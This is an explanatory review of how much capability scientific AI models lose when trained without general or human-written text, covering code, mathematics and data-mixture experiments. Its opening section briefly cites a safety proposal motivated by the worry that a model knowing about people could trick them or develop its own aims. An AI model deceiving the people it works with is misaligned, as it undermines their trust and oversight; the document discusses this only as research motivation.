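# The capability cost of training scientific AI without general and human-generated data

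## What would be left out of the training data, and how is the cost measured?

A restricted model is an AI model that developers train only on chosen technical domains, such as mathematics, computer code, scientific papers, or protein and genome sequences. Developers of today's leading language models instead combine technical material with general text, which includes broad web pages, books and conversation not selected for technical content. Some people who work on AI safety have suggested deliberately leaving out the general text. Whether this would make a system safe is a separate question from how much ability the system would lose, and researchers can already measure at least some of that loss.

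One version of the idea is called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes it as training a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, while using tools that inspect the model's internals to check that it is not reasoning about anything else. A model that has learned little about people should be less able to trick them. Hubinger also thought it might be less likely to become an agent with its own aims, since modelling agents may make a model more likely to become one.

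Hubinger also assessed whether each of the eleven proposals could compete, because a safe method is of little use if it is impractical or nobody wants the result. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train a system this way without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the resulting system could do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do.

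For STEM AI, Hubinger thought training competitiveness would depend on how hard STEM problems are for machine learning compared with problems in areas such as language or robotics. Machine learning had already made progress on theorem proving and protein folding by 2020, but how well those techniques would scale to difficult problems "remains to be seen". He was torn about performance. Confining a system to STEM could badly limit its uses, and it could not help with research on aligning other AI systems, which involves thinking about people. But a machine that solved protein folding or nanotechnology might be worth more than any other kind of AI. STEM is also hard to separate from other knowledge. An engineer who wants a faster processor has to know how existing chip factories work, which tools are on the market, and what the customer meant by an English description of the part.

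### Four degrees of restriction

"Only technical data" can mean quite different things, and there is no reason to expect them to cost the same. Four degrees are worth keeping apart:

1. Drop general text but keep technical prose, such as papers, textbooks and worked solutions.
2. Keep only code and formal material, such as proofs in a language that a computer can check.
3. Drop all human-written data.
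4. Take any of the above, and decide whether to let in data written by general models.

Meta came close to degree 1 in 2022 with Galactica, a language model trained mostly on scientific papers. Such a model still learns English and something about the people who write papers.

The small models that *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) trained from random weights on Python alone are an example of degree 2. Their training drew on 22 billion characters from public code repositories. Such data still includes some prose, because source code contains comments and strings in ordinary language, as *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) points out. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter filter, counting as code only executable programs without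 comments or surrounding explanation.

The classic example of degree 3 is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which learned Go from 140 million games against itself. Models of protein sequences arguably belong here too, since people didn't write the sequences. Investors are funding the approach again. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on games, founded the London company Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. The company aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, though that is not quite a promise to use no human data. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience and not from people, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning,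 and How to Start It Again*. There are also intermediate approaches. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), models train first on program-generated patterns and then on ordinary text or code.

Degree 4 is an option that can be turned on or off for each of the other three. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, trained models from random weights on millions of worked answers to mathematics and programming problems. This resembles degree 1, except that other language models, themselves trained on web text, wrote the answers. If general text teaches a model something useful, a new model trained on its answers can learn some of it indirectly. Sutton would exclude synthetic data for his own reasons; he and his cofounder call it "a big mistake".

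### Tokens, loss and the stages of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters, often whole words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that gives equal probability to each of 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. A loss of 3.4 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 30 equally likely tokens.

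Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers start with random weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and repeatedly adjust them to lower the loss on a large corpus. For Qwen-2.5, the family of general models that Hassid and colleagues used for comparison, the corpus was 18 trillion tokens. Continued pretraining applies the same process to domain text, starting from a finished general model. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a more targeted dataset, such as worked solutions. It used to be a short finishing step. Hassid and colleagues observe that developers now run the stages after pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens, as many as a leading model's entire pretraining used four or five years earlier, so a model that skips pretraining can still receive a lot of training.

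Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of a model's attempts earn a reward, so a model starting from nothing can learn only if it already produces some correct answers. This works in Go because even two players moving at random will produce a winner. But a randomly initialized network will practically never produce a proof of a hard theorem.

The cost can be measured because loss falls predictably. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) established that performance improves smoothly as developers scale up model size, data and computation together. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one model in a research family, describes a forecast that the team made from its smaller models and registered in advance. The forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters (another word for weights) and trained on 600 billion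 tokens. It took 300 times less computation than training that model. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which here gives 6 × 25 billion × 600 billion, or 9 × 10²², close to the 10²³ that Marin reports.

The essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) cautions that the clear relationship is between model size, the amount of data from one fixed distribution, and loss on that same distribution. Removing general text changes the distribution, so a forecast fitted to general models does not necessarily apply to restricted ones. A given drop in loss also does not produce a fixed gain in exam points.

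### Three ways to state the cost

Suppose a restricted model turns out worse at mathematics than a general one. Researchers have three ways of saying how much worse.

Researchers can report the cost as a benchmark gap at equal training budget, which is the difference in score on the same test between two models trained on the same number of tokens. Zhao and colleagues did this with a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens in seven domains. They removed code in one run and mathematics in another, and sampled the remaining domains more heavily to make up the difference. They call the results "fixed-budget substitution effects", which is a good name because each run compares the removed domain with the data that replaced it. Benchmark gaps are easy to understand, but they can mislead at the strict end of the scale because most tests are in English. Petty and colleagues warn that a model trained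 on almost no natural language may be unable to follow the prompt, even when the task is about code, so some of the measured gap for a degree 2 model could come from failing to understand the question.

The cost can also be measured in extra domain data. Hernandez and colleagues define effective data transferred as the additional Python that a model trained from scratch would need to match the loss of a same-sized model pretrained on other text. In their worked example, a model with 40 million parameters is pretrained on general text and then trained on 300,000 characters of Python. A model trained from scratch would need about 300 million more characters of Python to match it, a thousand times what the pretrained model used. Effective data transferred follows a power law in model size and in the amount of Python available. It is the natural measure when domain data is scarce.

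The remaining measure is extra computation. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from web text and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on the rest. They measured each model's loss on medical articles, then used the loss curve of models trained on unfiltered text to find how much computation those needed to reach the same loss. Unfiltered models needed about 1/7,000 of the computation used to train the largest filtered model, which they report as a 7,000-fold slowdown. That slowdown is on medicine, the subject they meant to damage. For a STEM AI, one would instead remove everything except science and measure the slowdown on science.

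These figures are hard to compare at a glance. If loss falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.05, a model whose loss is 10% too high would need 1.1²⁰, or nearly seven times, the computation to close the gap. The same result can therefore be reported as "10% worse" or as "needing nearly seven times the computation", and the second sounds much more alarming.

### Why two fair comparisons can disagree

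Take three invented models and a mathematics test:

| Model | Mathematics tokens | General tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 billion | none | 60% |
| B | 50 billion | 50 billion | 55% |
| C | 50 billion | none | 50% |

General text appears to lower the score by five points between A and B, which have the same total budget, and to raise it by five between C and B, which have the same mathematics. Both readings are correct, because in this example a general token improves mathematics performance, but by less than another mathematics token would. Which comparison matters depends on whether the second 50 billion tokens of mathematics exist. If they do not, nobody can build A, and the developer can only choose between B and C.

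Petty and colleagues ran both designs, with code and ordinary language as the two ingredients. Their "competitive" setting fixes the total amount of data, while their "additive" setting fixes the amount of language data and adds code to it. They acknowledge that a fixed total is artificial, since a developer who wants better code performance will usually just add code. They also acknowledge that the additive design increases computation along with the data. B, for example, trained on twice as many tokens as C, so the longer training may explain the difference between them. To control for this, they trained other models on the same larger total, using only language. The nearest equivalent here would be to train C on its mathematics twice.

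The experiments of Hassid and colleagues are a very lopsided fixed-data comparison. Every model was trained on about 100 billion tokens of worked answers, but the pretrained ones had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens, 180 times as many. The gap between the pretrained models and the others shows what full pretraining adds, but not whether using the same computation to train on more worked answers would have added as much.

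### Two expectations

Some researchers expect broad data to teach a kind of reasoning that narrow data cannot. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, states this view most directly. It trained a model on the 150,000 longest examples from a general collection with no dedicated mathematics or code. The model scored 37.5% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, ahead of a comparable version of Qwen3-8B. The paper hypothesizes that long, logically ordered text teaches sustained chains of reasoning, which then transfer to formal tasks. It also acknowledges that some of the examples may resemble logic puzzles, which would mean the training data included some formal reasoning.

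Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) go further in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, arguing that with enough computation "the best data filter is no data filter". They took a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept about 2% of it. With little computation, models trained on filtered data did better. Once the models reached 330 million parameters and trained for long enough, those trained on the unfiltered sample did better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions. This is only indirect evidence about restricted models, because the filters removed repetitive, non-English or low-quality pages rather than non-technical ones, and the scores were losses on general, educational and synthetic text. The experiment suggests that large models can get some use out of nearly any text, but it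 does not show that they need non-technical text, such as conversation, to do technical work such as algebra.

The opposite expectation is that enough domain data makes general text unnecessary. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, argued that specialists could be "narrow, yet powerful", and gave theorem provers and computer architects as examples. He proposed stripping a very capable learner of its factual knowledge, then tutoring copies of it, each in one field, with a controlled supply of information. But this plan assumes that a capable learner already exists, and for language models the dispute is partly about whether general text is what makes a learner capable. Hernandez and colleagues offer firmer support, having found that adding other programming languages to pretraining helped with Python much less than adding Python itself. They took this to show the value of training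 entirely on the domain of interest when there is enough data.

Hassid and colleagues' results don't clearly support either side. Their from-scratch models solve a fair share of competition problems, more than the first camp should have expected. But they write that pretraining "remains critical", because their pretrained models did better throughout. They also chose tasks that require little knowledge of the world, which they acknowledge favours models without pretraining. Biology or chemistry would be a harder test.

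## Does ordinary text make a model better at writing code?

Most models that write code have also learned from ordinary text. A developer can either continue pretraining a general model on code or mix text into the code corpus from the start. Training on text first speeds up the later training on code. Mixing in text seems to help small models that have little code to learn from, but to slightly hurt larger ones.

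### Starting from a text model

While building Codex, whose descendants powered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, OpenAI compared models that started from GPT-3, its general language model at the time, with models trained from scratch. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) collected 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and trained models of up to 12 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They expected starting from GPT-3 to help because they planned to test the models with requests in English, but were surprised to see no improvement. They suggest that the Python dataset may have been so large that the head start stopped mattering. Models that started from GPT-3 did converge faster, and the team used that start in all its later experiments.

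Two years later, Meta got what looks like the opposite answer. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) took Llama 2, a general model already trained on 2 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 500 billion tokens, mostly of code. They also trained an identical 7-billion-parameter model from random weights on the same 500 billion tokens. This control finished with the loss that Code Llama had reached 240 billion tokens earlier, about halfway through, and the gap was still growing.

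The control model was trained on the same mixture as Code Llama, which was 85% code, 8% text about code and 7% general text. The paper's introduction incorrectly describes it as trained on code only, and *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) repeats this. The experiment therefore compares training on some text with training on much more text. Llama 2 had also been trained on 80 billion tokens of code. If those helped as much as the later ones, they would account for a third of the 240-billion-token lead.

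The size of the code corpus may reconcile the two findings. Code may teach some of the same things as text, such as what the English words in a comment mean, but more slowly. If so, a model trained from scratch on little code would never catch up with one trained on text first, and text would improve the final result. With enough code it would catch up, and text would only save time. Hernandez and colleagues' thousandfold saving fits this explanation, since it came from a model given just 300,000 characters of Python.

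But Meta had more code than OpenAI, 859 gigabytes against 159, and used it on a smaller model. If a large corpus makes the head start irrelevant, the head start should have mattered less for Meta. The amount of code per parameter also counts against this explanation. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, tried three ratios at a fixed computing budget and got the lowest loss at 150 tokens of code per parameter, where the usual rule for ordinary text is 20. Codex, which gained nothing from the head start, had only about 8, while the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama had about 70.

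More likely, the two teams were looking at different things. A lead of 240 billion tokens is a measure of training speed, and OpenAI also found a gain in speed. Late in training, a big difference in tokens can mean only a small difference in loss. On one of the curves that Luo and colleagues fitted, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of code instead of 260 billion lowers its loss by only about 2%. The curve comes from a different corpus, so this is a rough guide, but a gain of that size would be hard to see on HumanEval, OpenAI's test of 164 hand-written problems, where each problem is worth 0.6 points. For its control model, Meta reported only the loss, so nobody can check whether the model with the lead also wrote more working programs.

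Corpus size may still matter in another way. Meta's run went through its code about twice, so the from-scratch model needed roughly two passes to reach the level Code Llama reached in one. New code would probably have helped it more than a second pass.

Meta needed no extra training to get this head start because Llama 2 already existed. A developer starting from scratch would have had to train on 2 trillion tokens, nearly all of them text, to save 240 billion tokens of mostly code. That is about eight tokens of training for each token saved, although the saving was still growing when the run ended. If the only goal is better code, training on text first is inefficient unless the developer has run out of code to train on.

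### Mixing text into the code

Luo and colleagues also ran the largest test of mixtures. They trained 117 models on pure code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion training tokens. Then they repeated all 117 runs with a mixture of 70% code and 30% text, and again with 30% code and 70% text. They counted only code tokens when comparing runs, so the text in a mixture was extra training data, which ought to favour the mixtures.

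The mixtures did better than pure code only when the model was small or had little code. On the fitted curves, a model with 32 million parameters does better with 30% text until it has about 300 tokens of code per parameter. At 940 million parameters, pure code is better regardless of the amount of code. Luo and colleagues suggest that small models learn something from text that they cannot get from limited code, while for larger models text is mostly a distraction.

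These results call for caution for two reasons. The clearest case of text helping, the 32-million-parameter example, seems to be an extrapolation, because it is well below the size of the smallest model in the experiment. The experiment also measures loss on a company's private code, with no request in English, so a model could get slightly worse at predicting code and still get better at doing what a user asks.

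Text hurt at 940 million parameters but helped Code Llama at 7 billion, which is also a little odd. The order of training may explain the difference. Code Llama trained on nearly all its text first and then on 500 billion tokens of mostly code, whereas a model trained on a mixture is still adjusting its weights to predict text at the last step. No experiment described here compares the two orders directly.

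*Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared three data mixtures for a 7-billion-parameter model and included measures of coding ability. In the table, GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems and MMLU is a set of exam questions from many subjects.

| Code : text : mathematics | Common coding tests | BigCodeBench (coding) | GSM8K | MMLU |
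|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 0 : 0 | 49.8 | 40.3 | 23.8 | 42.8 |
| 85 : 10 : 5 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| 70 : 20 : 10 | 48.3 | 38.3 | 64.5 | 62.9 |

Hui and colleagues write that the 70:20:10 mixture outperformed the others, and they suggest that text and mathematics may help with code once there is enough of them. The mixture did have the best average across all the tests, but pure code came first in both coding columns. Their suggestion rests on the mixture with 70% code beating the one with 85%, which is curious but doesn't show that text improves coding. The team chose 70:20:10 for the final model, which was surely right for a product that also has to do mathematics and answer questions.

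Even the pure-code model had probably been trained on plenty of ordinary text. The released Qwen2.5-Coder models started from Qwen2.5, a general model, and the test models seem to have done the same. The pure-code model scored 58.3% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday common sense where guessing gives 25%, which would be remarkable for a model trained only on code. If it did start from Qwen2.5, the first row of the table shows the effect of removing text from later training, and a model never trained on text might do worse.

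The same problem affects a newer comparison in *State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), which describes Mify-Coder, a 2.5-billion-parameter model from the Indian technology company Infosys. The team took a model trained on business text, trained it further on 50 billion tokens of pure code, and called the result a code-only baseline. They then tried different mixtures and settled on 78% code, 12% text and 10% mathematics.

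The published scores barely support that choice. Of HumanEval's 164 problems, the model trained on a mixture with 92.7% code solved 30 (18.3%), the one trained on the chosen mixture solved 29 (17.7%), and the one trained on a mixture with 75.8% code solved 28 (17.1%). The difference was larger on CruxEval-O, which tests whether a model can predict what a given function will return. The chosen mixture scored 17.5% there, against 12.4% for the one with more code. But the third mixture scored only 14.9%, even though it has almost the same share of text as the chosen one and only two percentage points more mathematics. Since such a small change in the mixture lowered the score by 2.6 points, a good part of the five-point gain could be noise. The shares of text and mathematics also rose together, so the gain could have come from either, and the paper gives no score for the code-only baseline.

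If text is added because code is scarce, code in another programming language is an alternative. *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters* (2025) compared models that read 64 billion tokens of one programming language twice with models that read them once, along with 64 billion tokens of a second language. Both groups therefore read 128 billion tokens in total. Adding a second language helped significantly for most of the languages with little code available. A restricted model could use a second language in this way without any general text.

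### What could the text be supplying?

Ordinary text might improve a model's understanding of what the user wants, its knowledge of the program's subject (such as payroll rules or hospital records), or its skill with algorithms. The usual tests measure these three in very different proportions.

| Test | What the model does | What it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on unseen code | Predicts the next token of an existing program | Familiarity with code |
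| MBPP | Writes a short function from an English description and three test cases | Understanding the request, simple algorithms |
| HumanEval | Completes a function from its first line and a description | The same, in a format common on GitHub |
| CruxEval-O | Works out what a function returns | Following an algorithm, with almost no English |
| PandasEval, BigCodeBench | Writes code that uses existing software libraries | Knowledge of programming tools |
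| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes a reported bug in a real project | A mixture of everything |

*Evaluating How Fine-tuning on Bimodal Data Effects Code Generation* (2022) explains that an MBPP prompt gives the problem in ordinary language plus the test cases, while a HumanEval prompt is Python code with the request in a docstring (the description that programmers write at the top of a function). A model trained only on GitHub code has seen many docstrings followed by the matching function, so if general text helps a model understand requests, one would expect the benefit to appear on MBPP. In early experiments, Rozière and colleagues found that adding some general text seemed to improve MBPP scores, which was one reason they kept it in the training mixture.

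Another of their results shows how much a coding score can depend on understanding the request. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama to follow instructions. It solved 46.2% of MBPP problems when shown three worked examples before each one, but only 20.4% without them, largely because it often failed to give its answer in the required format. Adding about 14,000 programming questions with tested solutions to the fine-tuning data raised the score without examples to 40.2%. The 7-billion-parameter version, oddly, did not have this problem to begin with. A small set of technical examples can therefore recover most of a loss that has little to do with programming ability. This is encouraging for restricted models, although this one had already been trained on 2 trillion tokens, and Meta's own models generated the questions and solutions.

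General text doesn't guarantee understanding either. Codex started from GPT-3 and still had difficulty with docstrings that described long chains of operations.

There is much less evidence about knowledge of the field a program is used in. Scores on PandasEval, which involves a popular library for handling tables of data, differed by only one problem across the three Infosys mixtures. On BigCodeBench, Qwen's pure-code model scored higher than the models trained on either mixture. But these tests require knowledge of software, which a code corpus has plenty of. None involves a task like writing a payroll system, where the programmer has to know what overtime is, so they would not show whether leaving out general text weakens this kind of knowledge.

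Text with little or no code in it gives a model almost no ability to program algorithms. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3 solved almost none of the HumanEval problems. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters whose corpus was 8% GitHub code, solved about 11%, roughly the same as a Codex model one twentieth its size. The uncertain CruxEval-O gain is almost the only evidence on whether text adds algorithmic skill to a model already trained on plenty of code.

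### How much English is in "code only"?

Code datasets usually contain quite a lot of ordinary text. Petty and colleagues' point about comments and strings applies to every pure-code model above, and developers often favour the files with the most explanation. Infosys, for instance, used the ratio of comments to code and the density of docstrings as signs of quality. The Qwen team's "source code" category included pull requests and commits, where programmers describe what they changed and why. The team also added web documentation, tutorials and blog posts about code. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, four rounds of filtering this web material raised the average score on HumanEval and MBPP from 41.6% to 46.8%.

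Code datasets include comments and technical prose that people wrote for other people. A model trained on them learns English, along with something about what users complain about and how programmers argue. The results for pure code therefore show the effect of dropping web pages and novels while keeping technical prose, or at most of keeping only code with its comments. None of the papers on mixture experiments reports removing the comments from the code. A developer who did so would remove the most obvious way for a code-only model to learn what an English request means.

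Researchers also know little about how well such models understand the prose that programmers regularly work with, including bug reports, commit messages and developers' discussions. Peña and Herbold (2026) point out in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* that this is because most of the evidence comes from benchmarks focused on code.

### Models that have read only old books

Modern web text contains code, which makes it hard to tell how much the ordinary text contributes to a model's coding ability. Training on old text avoids this problem. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They also trained a second model, with the same design and the same amount of computation, on modern web pages, which include some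 code.

To test coding, Levine and colleagues gave HumanEval problems to a series of such pairs at different scales, with a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. A problem counted as solved if any of a model's 100 attempts succeeded. The old-text models did far worse than their twins, though they improved slowly as training computation grew. All their correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to one of the examples. In the answer the paper shows, the prompt contains a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model has to write the decoder. It did so by copying the encoder and changing a plus sign to a minus.

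Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but a model might also make a one-character change by luck in 100 attempts. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and on handling numbers, so poor English doesn't explain why it could hardly program.

The corpus has two flaws that bias the result in opposite directions. First, some later material slipped in, since the model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues also criticize this leakage in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), and they built a more strictly filtered model. Second, scanning errors make old text harder to learn from. In Levine and colleagues' tests, training on machine-scanned text was only 30% as efficient as training on the same text transcribed by people,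 or 70% after simple cleaning.

The results change once the model gets proper training in code. *talkie-1930-coder*, by the developer ricdomolm, is a version of talkie fine-tuned on 100,000 recordings of AI agents working through software problems. On 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it solved an average of 4.5% (about 20 tasks) over five runs. ricdomolm's *talkie-web-coder*, the web-trained twin fine-tuned in the same way, averaged 5.8% (about 26 tasks) over three runs. Single runs ranged from 16 to 23 tasks for the old-text model and from 23 to 31 for the web-trained one, so with this few runs the true difference could be very small.

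These results are weak evidence that books from before 1931 prepare a model for software engineering nearly as well as the modern web does. Both models fail about 95% of the tasks, and the few they solve may be easy enough that pretraining hardly matters. The recordings also come from modern AI agents that were trained on web text, so the old-text model learned from the web indirectly. Measuring what the old books contributed would require fine-tuning a model with random weights on the same 100,000 recordings, and nobody has published that comparison.

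## What do ordinary text and code each contribute to mathematical reasoning?

A restricted model is trained on code and mathematics but not ordinary text, so it matters whether the first two can replace the third. Early studies suggested that code could be a good substitute, since models trained on it seemed to reason better even about law and analogies. Newer experiments suggest that programs alone do little for mathematics and that explanations and worked solutions are more useful. Researchers have hardly tested how much mathematical ability a model loses without ordinary text.

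### The early case for code

Programs spell out every step with little ambiguity, so a model might learn step-by-step reasoning from them. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* They compared PanGu, a family of Chinese language models trained only on text, with a new 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on similar text plus 50 gigabytes of Python. The new model scored higher than the PanGu model of the same size on all four reasoning tests that did not involve code. On three of them, it also beat a PanGu model five times larger.

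None of the tests was in mathematics, and most of the gains were small. The score on Chinese legal exam questions rose from 27.0% to 28.7%, and on science questions from 45.9% to 46.1%. The biggest gain was on logic, from 36.4% to 40.9%, but every score the paper gives for that test is a multiple of 1/22, so the new model probably got just one more question right. As Petty and colleagues point out, the new model also trained on about 42 billion tokens, compared with 26.5 billion for PanGu, so it might have done better for that reason alone.

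*To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) kept the amount of data fixed. Zhao and colleagues report that its overall results were best when about a quarter of the corpus was code, and that knowledge suffered badly once code passed three quarters.

Petty and colleagues also controlled for data volume. Their tests included arithmetic with long numbers. In one multiple-choice question, on 68824 times 42716, the wrong answers include "banana" and "house". As code replaced text, arithmetic accuracy rose until code made up 40% to 50% of the data, then tended to fall. Both changes were larger for longer numbers. Scores on general knowledge and on understanding what a remark implies fell as the share of code rose.

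The fall after the peak is the result most relevant to a restricted model. It may have occurred because arithmetic draws on something in ordinary text, or only because the models trained on little English had trouble interpreting the question.

Petty and colleagues found that code also made their models better at turning English sentences into logical formulas. The models had become better at working out who did what to whom. Learning to close brackets explains little of the improvement, because the share of outputs with balanced brackets hardly changed.

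### Taking out the pure code

Zhao and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had defined "code" too broadly. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, had counted Markdown, HTML and CSS, much of which is ordinary web writing with formatting marks. So Zhao and colleagues separated bare programs from code mixed with explanation, such as notebooks, question-and-answer pages and worked problems in finance or scientific computing. Their no-code run left out only the bare programs.

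They trained mixture-of-experts models from random weights. In these models, each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks. Training lasted 24,000 steps of 2,048 sequences each. At a typical length of 4,096 tokens per sequence, each run probably used only about 200 billion of the corpus's 10 trillion tokens.

The model trained with pure code scored 14.38% lower on mathematics than the one trained without it. This appears to be a relative difference rather than one in percentage points, because the paper also reports a 71.53% drop on a test where no model in its appendix scores above 20%. The appendix gives average mathematics scores for four other models, two of them "dense", meaning that every token passes through the whole network.

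| Model | All data | Without pure code | Without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of 32 experts | 36.2 | 38.5 | 17.7 |
| Mixture of 16 experts | 31.6 | 32.9 | 16.0 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 45.1 | 46.6 | 26.7 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 20.1 | 25.1 | 9.7 |

Leaving out pure code raised the average by 1.3 to 5.0 points, while leaving out mathematics roughly halved it. Code may still help with mathematics, but it does not replace mathematical data.

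The paper's further claim, that code does the most harm on hard problems, has weaker support. In the main experiment, code was associated with a 47% drop on the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench, but in all four appendix models, the version with code did better on that test. Results on the competition problems in MATH are more consistent, with the version without code ahead every time. The appendix also seems to contain copying errors, since it gives the two mixture-of-experts models identical averages, to two decimal places, for programming and several other skills.

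Even a reliable drop would show only that a token of pure code improves a model's mathematics less than an average token of the other data, not that learning to program makes a model worse at mathematics. When Zhao and colleagues removed the code, they replaced it with more of everything else, including mathematics. If code had been 20% of the mixture, for instance, every other domain would have grown by a quarter. The models without code may have done better because they were trained on more mathematics.

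An older result supports this reading. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek trained some models on code and others on general text, then trained both on mathematics. The models that started with code became better at solving mathematical problems, whether or not they could run programs while solving them. Because code replaced only the general text, the result suggests that code can prepare a model for mathematics better than ordinary text does, while still being less useful than more mathematics. This is encouraging for restricted models, but code from public repositories normally includes comments, so the result may not hold for programs without them.

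### Is explanation the useful ingredient?

If bare programs don't improve reasoning, something else in the earlier "code" data must have. Zhao and colleagues credit the mixed material, in which text accompanies code or mathematics. A page that states a problem, explains a method and then gives the code contains some of the thinking behind the program as well as the result. Petty and colleagues had already speculated that pairing code with a description of what it does might matter for tasks outside programming.

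If this is right, the training data for a restricted model should still include textbooks, notebooks and question-and-answer pages, but could leave out most conversation. Degree 1 of the restriction, which keeps technical prose, would then reduce capability much less than degree 2, which keeps only code and formal material.

But Zhao and colleagues reached this conclusion by elimination. They did not test whether removing the mixed material lowered scores. They also kept general web pages, books and Wikipedia in the training data, so every model was trained on plenty of ordinary English. Their results therefore cannot show whether explanations would be enough for a model trained without it.

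The no-code models also saw some code in training. The one with 5 billion parameters still solved 25% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with 49% for the version trained on everything. It must have learned to program from the mixed material or from code elsewhere in the corpus. Perhaps that was enough to provide whatever benefit code has for reasoning, and more code added nothing.

In a follow-up experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested one kind of explanation more directly by replacing part of their mathematics data with samples they call "cognitive scaffolds", keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. The average mathematics score rose by 17.56%. Scores rose by 23.17% on MATH but fell by 6.29% on GSM8K, the set of school problems.

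Most people would not call these scaffolds prose. The team found them by training a simple classifier to tell code from web text, running it on the mathematics, and keeping whatever looked most like code. They set a strict threshold, partly to exclude ordinary mathematical writing. The selected samples were about five times as long as those in the comparison corpus and far more heavily indented. One example in the paper solves a divisibility problem under numbered headings, with a check at the end. The experiment is therefore evidence for the value of long solutions that lay out every step, and weaker evidence about explanation in general. It also lacks a comparison with samples of the same length but a looser layout.

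Fine-tuning experiments support the same conclusion. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answer programming requests in ten languages. They then damaged or rewrote the answers in various ways and fine-tuned general models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each version. Damaging the structure, such as by deleting all the spaces, generally hurt performance in mathematics more than damaging the meaning, such as by replacing informative variable names with placeholders. Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code. The same programs rewritten as numbered steps in plain English generally worked worst.

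This last result counts against the idea that prose is the useful part. Still, the models had all been trained on enormous amounts of prose before the experiment, so more of it may have added little. The English versions also described programs, not mathematical arguments. The result might be quite different for a model trained from random weights.

Shao and colleagues found that training on research papers from the arXiv preprint server brought no notable improvement on their mathematics tests, so developers can't assume that all text with equations will improve mathematical reasoning. One possible reason is that papers leave out steps that an expert reader can fill in, whereas most of the tests ask for those steps.

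### Mathematical web pages or worked solutions?

A developer who keeps only mathematical data still has to choose what kind. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared mathematical web pages from the FineMath collection with worked solutions from the MathLake collection. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each, varying the share of solutions from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Since they had only 277 million tokens of solutions, a higher share also meant more repetition. They measured each model's loss on the solutions to GSM8K problems.

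| Share of worked solutions | Passes through the solutions | Loss on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.785 |
| 10% | about 4 | 1.613 |
| 20% | about 7 | 1.608 |
| 50% | about 18 | 1.768 |
| 90% | about 32 | 2.402 |
| 100% | about 36 | 7.513 |

The best mixture was 20% solutions. Training on web pages alone came fairly close to that result, but training on solutions alone did far worse, with a loss equivalent to choosing among about 1,800 equally likely tokens, compared with five for the best mixture. The model trained only on solutions had memorized its training data. Its loss on the training text fell to 0.2 while its loss on GSM8K kept rising.

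Repetition alone can't explain the collapse. The model trained on 90% solutions went through them almost as many times as the one trained only on solutions, yet it avoided the worst of the collapse. The billion tokens of web pages in its training data made the difference. They may have taught the model some mathematics, or just added enough variety to make pure memorization a poor strategy. If the variety was what helped, other fresh material, such as code, might have worked too, but Huang and colleagues did not try any.

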